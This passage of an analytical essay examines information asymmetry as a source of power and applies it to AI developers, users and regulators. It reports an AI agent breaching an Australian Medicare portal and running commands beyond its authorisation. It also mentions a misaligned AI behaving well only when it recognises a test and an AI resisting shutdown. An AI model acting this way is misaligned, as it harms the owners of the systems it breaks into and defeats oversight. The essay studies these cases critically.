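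*The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) argues for a broader definition of power, which includes the ability to bring about outcomes with other people's help as well as against their resistance. Information gives people this kind of power. The restaurant owner's assistant can do more for the restaurant because he sees the price of fish. But the owner is no worse off when the assistant learns the price, so the broader definition does not support a claim about power *over* people.

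Not everyone who gains from another person's ignorance has power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses a proposal by the political scientist Keith Dowding that people who get what they want without trying are lucky rather than powerful. The buyer who could not observe her supplier's cost left every low-cost supplier a rent of 8, including any who would never have lied to her. An honest supplier seems lucky in Dowding's sense, because he did nothing to get the money.

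### Officials, repairmen and professionals

Weber's essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, is an early account of how agents gain power over their principals by knowing more. He thought a political ruler facing trained officials was like an amateur facing an expert, whether the ruler was a monarch, a parliament or the people. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees about abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them, treating them as an amateur's passing ideas.

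Weber thought an absolute monarch is in one respect weaker than a constitutional one. The absolute monarch depends entirely on his officials for information, while a constitutional king can also learn what they are doing from public criticism. The ruler with more formal authority can therefore have less real authority. Dahl describes a similar case in which a company president's top officials carry out every policy he announces, but each policy came from the head of sales.

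Officials also work to keep their advantage. Weber accepted that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, but he observed that bureaucracies conceal far more than their work requires. They especially resist parliamentary investigations because they prefer a poorly informed and therefore powerless parliament.

The sociologist Michel Crozier found the same behaviour much lower in an organisation. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), he studied factories run by the French state tobacco monopoly, where rules settled almost everything except what to do when a machine broke down. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so production workers depended on them, and managers could not check their work. The maintenance workers passed on their skills by word of mouth, and plans and written instructions for the machines had disappeared from the workshops. Crozier concluded that people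 gain power by controlling a source of uncertainty that matters to others.

A hypothetical example shows why the missing plans mattered. Suppose a stopped machine costs a factory 1,000 a day and an outside mechanic would need five days to learn how to repair it. The maintenance workers could then demand favours worth almost 5,000 before the manager would be better off calling in the outsider. If a written manual cut the learning time to one day, that limit would fall to 1,000, even though the maintenance workers would know as much as before.

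David Mechanic (1962) studied secretaries, hospital attendants, prison inmates and others who have considerable power in an organisation but little authority. He traced their power to access to, and control over, people, information and "instrumentalities", such as equipment and other resources. He also listed factors that affect how much power they have, including their effort, their willingness to use power, how long they have been there, how central their position is and how hard they are to replace. In his account, information is therefore one source of power among several, and two secretaries who know the same things may have very different amounts of power.

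Professionals have an advantage that is harder to remove. In *Professional as agent*, Sharma (1997) studied firms that hire professional service organisations for specialised work and give them limited authority to make decisions. He argued that this relationship differs in kind from others, such as that between owners and managers. A client could attend every meeting with her lawyer and still not know whether he had chosen the best argument. She would need much of his training to judge that, so the gap in knowledge is likely to last as long as she needs a lawyer.

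These cases support the claim that an information advantage can belong to a lasting position, but not all advantages do. A used-car seller knows more than the buyer only until the buyer has driven the car for a while. Officials also don't always know more than the people they regulate. Weber thought private firms know their own business better than the state does, because a firm loses money when it miscalculates, while an official rarely suffers for a mistake in his statistics.

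### Knowing everything and being able to do nothing

The weakest step in the argument is from knowing more to being able to impose an outcome. Suppose the landowner's neighbour can see everything the driller does but has no way to contact either of them. The neighbour knows more than she does, but nothing she or the driller does depends on him, so by Dahl's measure his power over both is zero. Dahl held in general that one person cannot have power over another without some connection between them. He also described the resources on which power rests as inert until someone exploits them.

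The same knowledge becomes valuable if the neighbour can talk to the landowner and the driller. If the landowner trusted his reports completely, she could pay the driller for studying the ground and raise her average gain from 60 to 70. The neighbour could therefore charge her almost 10 for his reports, or charge the driller almost 10 to stay silent, because the reports would cost the driller his whole rent.

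An agent who can act unobserved may still be unable to impose what he wants. The driller could have skipped the study without the landowner knowing, but the bonus she offered led him to choose what she wanted. Hiding which act he chooses therefore does not by itself give an agent the power to bring about outcomes the principal cannot prevent, since she may prevent them by changing what he gains from each act.

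Weber saw similar limits to the power of officials. He argued that being indispensable was not enough to give them power, because slaves would then have held power in every economy that depended on their labour. A monarch also had a far stronger position over his officials than a feudal lord had over his vassals, because he could always replace an inconvenient official with someone else hoping for promotion. Officials without property depended most on their posts, so Weber thought that a ruler who recruited them gained power over them, even without understanding their work any better.

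### How an employer gains power from not knowing

In *A Political and Economic Case for the Democratic Enterprise*, Bowles and Gintis (1993) model an employer who has power over workers partly because she cannot fully control their work. By their definition, A has power over B if A can penalise B, or threaten to, and so change B's actions in ways that serve A's interests, while B cannot do the same to A.

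Bowles and Gintis call an exchange contested when one party's offering has a feature that the other values, that is costly to provide and that no court can adequately enforce. Their main example is effort at work. Effort is hard to measure, and a court might not accept a manager's impression that someone is slacking, so the employer has to enforce it herself. She can do this through what they call contingent renewal, a simple method in which she keeps workers whose effort satisfies her and dismisses the rest.

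The threat of dismissal works only if losing the job would leave the worker worse off. Suppose a worker lives on 300 a week when unemployed and needs another 50 a week to make up for the effort of working hard. If a court could enforce hard work, the employer would have to pay him only 350 a week. But at that wage he would be no better off working hard than unemployed, so he would have no reason to fear dismissal.

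Now suppose the employer notices slacking in one week out of ten. A worker who slacks for a week saves effort worth 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of losing his job. To keep him working hard, losing the job must cost him at least 500. If he would then be out of work for ten weeks, that comes to 50 a week, so the employer has to pay 400. The 500 is what Bowles and Gintis call the enforcement rent, the difference between what the job is worth to the worker and what he could expect without it.

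The table gives the lowest wage at which he works hard, depending on what the employer can see or prove.

| What the employer can see or prove | What dismissal must cost the worker | Weekly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Notices slacking 10% of the time | 500 | 400 |
| Notices slacking 50% of the time | 100 | 360 |
| Always notices it, but cannot prove it | 50 | 355 |
| Can prove it in court | 0 | 350 |

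The worker thus earns a rent because of the employer's ignorance, and she can threaten to take it away by dismissing him. The less she can see, the more she has to pay him, and the more he loses if she dismisses him. With an enforceable contract, she would get the same work for 50 less a week, but he would lose nothing by leaving, so she would have no power over him in Bowles and Gintis's sense. A party can therefore get more of what it wants while having less power, if power means the ability to penalise.

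Higher wages also cause unemployment in their model. Employers pay more than is needed to fill their vacancies, so more people want these jobs than can get them. Bowles and Gintis say employers are on the "short side" of the market because they can hire as many people as they like, while some workers cannot find a job at the going wage.

The worker can harm the employer too. He could quit or, as Bowles and Gintis put it, burn down the factory. But if he threatens to do so unless she raises his pay, she can refuse and hire one of the unemployed. Carrying out the threat would only make him worse off, so she does not believe it. She would carry out her threat to fire him for slacking, because otherwise other workers would learn that she tolerates it.

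Bowles and Gintis argue that the worker's extra pay reflects autonomy rather than power, even though he makes the employer pay more than she wants to. The extra pay comes from her inability to dictate his effort, and he cannot use that inability to threaten her.

Bowles and Gintis's answer depends on their definition of power. If power is the ability to bring about outcomes that another person would reject and cannot prevent, the worker has some, because he can slack for a week and will probably get away with it. Their answer also assumes that the employer can replace him with an equally good worker. The factory managers Crozier studied could not easily replace their maintenance workers, so they had to take those workers' demands seriously. Bowles and Gintis set aside the case in which workers threaten an employer collectively. An agent with private information may therefore be in a weak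 or a strong position, depending on how easily the principal can do without him.

There is evidence that the threat of dismissal affects how people work. *Institutions and Contract Enforcement* (2008) studied a market with incomplete contracts, where firms and workers dealt with each other repeatedly. Barriers to dismissal strongly reduced workers' performance because they weakened the threat of firing. The same reasoning applies to loans, as *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me* explains. A lender cannot easily enforce a borrower's promise to avoid risks, so it may offer attractive terms and threaten to end the relationship if the borrower behaves badly.

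The threat of dismissal fails if the agent has nothing to lose. Bowles and Gintis mention workers who do not care about extra income, and others who would work as hard as they can without any threat. An AI could resemble either. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the principal's equivalent of dismissal is refusing to deploy the AI, and this threat could discipline a misaligned AI only if the AI gained enough from deployment.

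### When a bargainer is stronger for knowing less

The employer in the table would still rather see more, because she could then pay less. But in other situations, a party does better by knowing less. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by being unable to receive messages, since a threat cannot influence someone who never hears it.

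In one of his examples, two people have parachuted into unfamiliar country some distance apart. Each has a radio, and one of them will have to walk to the other. If both radios work, they can argue about who should walk. But if one announces where he is and says he will wait there because his radio can send but not receive, the other cannot argue with him and has to walk. The man with the broken receiver gets his way because he knows less than his companion.

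His ignorance helps only because his companion knows about it. If the receiver had failed without her knowledge, each of them might have waited for the other. He is in a stronger position because he cannot give way, and things other than a broken receiver could have the same effect. Schelling argued more broadly that a bargainer who can bind himself may gain by it, because his opponent then has to adjust.

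Knowing less strengthened Crémer's landowner in the same way, by making her threat not to rehire the driller more believable. Giving a party more information therefore sometimes reduces its power, so information and power are not the same thing.

### A source of power, an expression of it or power itself

The claim that unequal information is a form of unequal power can mean three things. People may gain power by knowing more. They may know more because they are already powerful. Or the difference in what they know may be the same thing as the difference in their power.

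LaCroix describes informational asymmetry as "a structural expression of power", because the companies that build AI systems have access to their design and data while many of the people affected do not. He also says that those who control information exercise power through it, which makes the asymmetry a means of power as well as an expression of it. He recommends "reframing power as informational asymmetry" so that alignment researchers can discuss inequality in terms they already use.

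The first and last of these claims are hard to combine. If unequal information expresses power, then power must be something else that produces it, not the unequal information itself. LaCroix may intend the reframing only as a convenient vocabulary, but it could suggest that equal information would give people equal power. He does not believe this, since he says that affected people lack both transparency and recourse. A resident who could read every line of a predictive policing program but could not challenge its use would know what the developers know and still have no say in where the police patrol.

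Some unequal information results from unequal power. Officials use their position to keep parliament uninformed, and the hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's model decides how much the AI may learn about its patients. But in many of the earlier examples, nobody used power to make the information unequal. The low-cost supplier knows his costs because he does the work, and the restaurant owner's assistant knows the price of fish because he is at the market.

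A stronger case for treating information and power as identical can start from a general dispute about resources. The philosopher Peter Morriss called it a fallacy to reduce a power to the thing that provides it. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replied that this is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally. The power money gives, for example, depends on how much everyone else has. Information is relational in the same way, because knowing about the loose cable gives the mechanic no advantage over an owner who also knows about it. An information asymmetry might then be the relational measure Dowding has in mind.

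Even a relational measure of information leaves out who makes the offer. LaCroix's *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) holds that a principal with complete information essentially has complete bargaining power. This is true in the standard model, but only because the principal there makes an offer that the agent can only accept or refuse. If the supplier makes the offer to the buyer instead, and his unit cost is 2, he can ask 48 for 8 units, which is exactly what they are worth to her, and keep a gain of 32. If his unit cost is 4, he can ask 42 for 6 units and keep 18. She gains nothing in either case, whether or not she knows his cost.

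| Who makes the offer | Average gains if both know the cost | Average gains if only the supplier knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Buyer 25, supplier 0 | Buyer 20, supplier 4 |
| Supplier | Buyer 0, supplier 25 | Buyer 0, supplier 25 |

Even when the buyer and supplier both know the cost, one of them takes everything, so equal information does not produce equal bargaining power. In this example, hiding the cost moves at most 4 from the buyer to the supplier and wastes 1, while changing who makes the offer costs the buyer 20 or more. This is compatible with Dowding's view that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. On that view, though, a person's power depends on the choices open to both sides as well as on what each knows.

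The evidence therefore best supports the view that information is a source of power. An agent who knows more than his principal gains power over her to the extent that he can act on what he knows and she cannot make his choices serve her ends or easily replace him. He can then use that power to keep her uninformed, as the officials did, which may prolong the gap.

If information is a source of power rather than a form of it, a principal can weaken an agent's hold over her without learning what he knows. Weber described rulers who did this by having their experts deliberate in councils. The ruler could use one expert to keep another in check, and got a fuller picture of each question than any single adviser would have given him. Weber would not say how well this had worked in general. In modern states, single ministers replaced the councils as governments came to need faster and clearer decisions.

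## What developers, users and the public know about AI systems

Weber's officials decided how much parliament could learn about their work. A company that develops an AI system is also a better-informed agent, with a similar advantage over its customers, its regulators and everyone else the system affects.

### Who can inspect a system and who can contest it

LaCroix divides the people around an AI system into shareholders and stakeholders. Shareholders are the people who create, deploy or profit from the system, including regulators and ordinary users, whether or not they own shares. Stakeholders are the people the system affects, directly or indirectly. Someone can belong to both groups, but LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment when the groups are made up of different people, such as when an algorithm raises a company's profits while harming the public.

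LaCroix contrasts shareholders, who have privileged access, with stakeholders, who can neither inspect nor contest a system. This contrast describes developers better than users. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers know how they built a system and what data they trained it on. They can also read its intermediate reasoning and run experiments on it. People outside the leading companies know much less and cannot see the training data of the best models from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

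A user is a shareholder on LaCroix's list but knows little more about the inside of the system than a stakeholder does. Her advantage is that she can stop paying for the system, an option not open to a resident of an area that police patrol based on a program's output.

LaCroix's framework allows anyone affected by a system to count as a principal. Nyrup accepts this for cases such as privacy on an online platform, where the owners and users both delegate tasks to the same system, but it serves the owners much better. He contrasts this with a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips and never used any technology made from them. Her death is a grave injustice, but she delegated nothing to an AI system. Nyrup suggests that her complete exclusion from such delegation is a core part of the injustice, so describing it as a delegation problem misses the point.

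Nyrup is right if a principal is someone for whom an agent acts. The distinction also matters in practice, because a principal can change the agent's pay, limit its choices or dismiss it, while people who delegated nothing have to rely on the law, public pressure or the principal's goodwill.

### Paying a provider whose work the user cannot check

Yoo and Giannetti's *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* applies the hidden-action model to AI, with the user as the principal and the developer as the agent. The user may not see how much effort the developer puts into aligning a system with ethical aims.

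Suppose a shop wants an AI system to answer its customers. In this invented example, careful alignment work costs the developer 30 and brings the shop 100 on average, while less careful work costs 10 and brings 60.

Yoo and Giannetti propose the same solution that worked for the driller who had savings and did not mind risk. The developer pays the shop a fixed "alignment price", here 70, and keeps the whole benefit, so the developer does the careful work even if the shop cannot observe it. They acknowledge that their model also assumes a fully rational developer and leaves out social pressure and changing technology.

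The model has one principal, so the contract reflects only the interests of that principal and the agent. Suppose careful work cost 60 instead of 30. The shop and the developer would then have 40 to share from the careful version and 50 from the less careful one, so they would choose the less careful one. They would make the same choice even if the less careful version did 40 worth of harm to people outside the contract, which would reduce its total value to 10. A contract that works perfectly for the user can therefore still be bad for Nyrup's excluded people.

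Many users pay for AI by the token, and the provider counts the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives the provider a reason to misreport the count. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the user sees only the text.

Suppose a reply of 6,000 characters uses 1,500 tokens, priced at $10 per million. The correct charge is 1.5 cents. If the provider reports that the model wrote the same words in 2,000 shorter tokens, it can charge 2 cents, a third more. The mechanic who billed for a filter he never changed was overcharging in the same way. The extra half cent makes almost no difference to the user, but a provider may sell billions of replies.

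The paper's remedy is to charge per character. At 2.50 dollars per million characters, the reply costs 1.5 cents however the provider claims the model split it into tokens, and the user can count the characters herself. She still cannot check a charge for reasoning the provider does not show her. The provider also still gains from longer replies, though she can see that they are long.

A provider that charges by the character can still quietly answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. If the price of a task is 10, and the task costs the provider 6 with the advertised model and 2 with the cheaper one, the switch doubles the profit from 4 to 8. To detect this, a user could send test questions that only the advertised model usually gets right. But a provider that recognised the tests could use the advertised model for those questions alone, just as a misaligned AI that recognises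 a test can behave well until deployment.

### What the law expects of a better-informed agent

Under the common law of agency, agents such as lawyers and company directors owe their clients and companies duties that do not depend on a detailed contract. Kolt asks how well these duties would work for AI agents, relying mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an American summary of this law.

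An agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts it knows or should know that matter to its duties, or that it knows the principal would want. It must also reveal its own breaches and show that it disclosed enough. In the economic models, it is usually the principal who has to find a way to get the information out of the agent.

Requiring the same of an AI agent seems reasonable, but Kolt notes that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an agent "knows" or whether it reports that accurately. A court would find it hard to decide whether the agent had withheld a fact or never had it.

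The law also requires an agent to stay within its authority, interpret the principal's wishes reasonably, and sometimes ask what the principal wants. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to treat customers. Kolt suggests training agents to remain uncertain about their principals' goals, which should make them ask more often, like the robot that waited for approval before booking a holiday. Each question takes up some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating.

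The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. Human agents are tempted to do these things for their own benefit. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but profit-seeking companies develop the most advanced ones. An AI agent might use a customer's private information to write personalised advertising or to train a new model. If one company's AI agents act for both buyer and seller in a negotiation, it is unclear how the company should treat the conflict. Kolt discusses a proposal to presume that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user.

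Delegation complicates all three duties. Human agents can normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. AI agents can create other AI agents as they work. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI that created it or also to the human principal, who may know much less about the subagent than that AI does.

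These duties fit AI agents least well when they have to be enforced. Under the *Restatement*, only a person or an organisation that can hold rights and obligations can be an agent. Courts deter such agents with fines and the loss of a licence, but an AI system does not, by default, care about money or freedom. Developers could perhaps make it care, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that an AI with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest with whoever it worked for. An AI that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they lack competence, which penalties would not give them.

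Penalties can still influence the company behind the system, so it may make more sense to place the duties on the company. That requires someone to know what the system did. Kolt sees an advantage over human agents here, because developers can design AI agents to keep detailed records of everything they do. Someone still has to read those records in time for them to be useful.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

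In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia.

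OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
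|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other government bodies have been told | 92 |

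The delay had several causes. OpenAI found the incident while looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so for much of the first 54 days it may have had the evidence without knowing it. Its security team then knew about the incident for at least 29 days before the Australian government did. OpenAI sent an email at 2.42am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

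On LaCroix's list, regulators are shareholders with privileged access to AI systems. In this case, however, the government was an outsider that had delegated nothing to the agent and depended on OpenAI to learn what the agent had done to the government's website. The public depended on both OpenAI and the government to learn about it. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

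OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

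Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November, his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could heavily penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, which the AI Safety Institute would carry out. The government has published the 18 recommendations of its own review but not the full report, and Albanese suggested it was withheld for national security reasons.

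How large a penalty has to be depends on how likely the government is to discover an incident by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting to an incident costs a company 10 in repairs and bad publicity. If the company stays silent, the regulator finds out one time in five, and the company then bears the same cost plus a fine *F*. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

0.2 × (10 + *F*) ≥ 10,

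so the fine must be at least 40. If the regulator would find out only one time in fifty, it must be at least 490. Independent checks therefore make a reporting duty easier to enforce.

A duty to report incidents only after discovering them gives a company a reason not to look for them. OpenAI could not have reported the breach if it had never reviewed its old training runs. The Australian review suggests an offence that would avoid this problem. A company would be criminally liable if a model it developed did harm and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know a computer was dangerous.

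### Disclosure duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. Users and the public therefore learn more about a developer's testing, but they still cannot check most of the summary, because the developer writes it and may leave out trade secrets. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives outsiders a source of information that the company does not control.

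Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so the Medicare breach, as OpenAI described it, would probably not have qualified. If a 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it did.

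Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. This narrows the information gap that Kolt describes between developers and outsiders, although a summary does not let anyone inspect the data itself. The Act also provides for human oversight and post-release monitoring of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Kolt doubts that people can do either well enough on their own when AI agents work faster than their overseers and on a far larger scale.

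The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The definition may not cover an incident in which an agent reads a server's program files but does no further damage.

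Both reporting duties narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what a regulator knows. They do less for an organisation harmed by an AI system, because the reports go to an office in California or Brussels. Even if the Medicare breach had met both definitions, neither duty would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.
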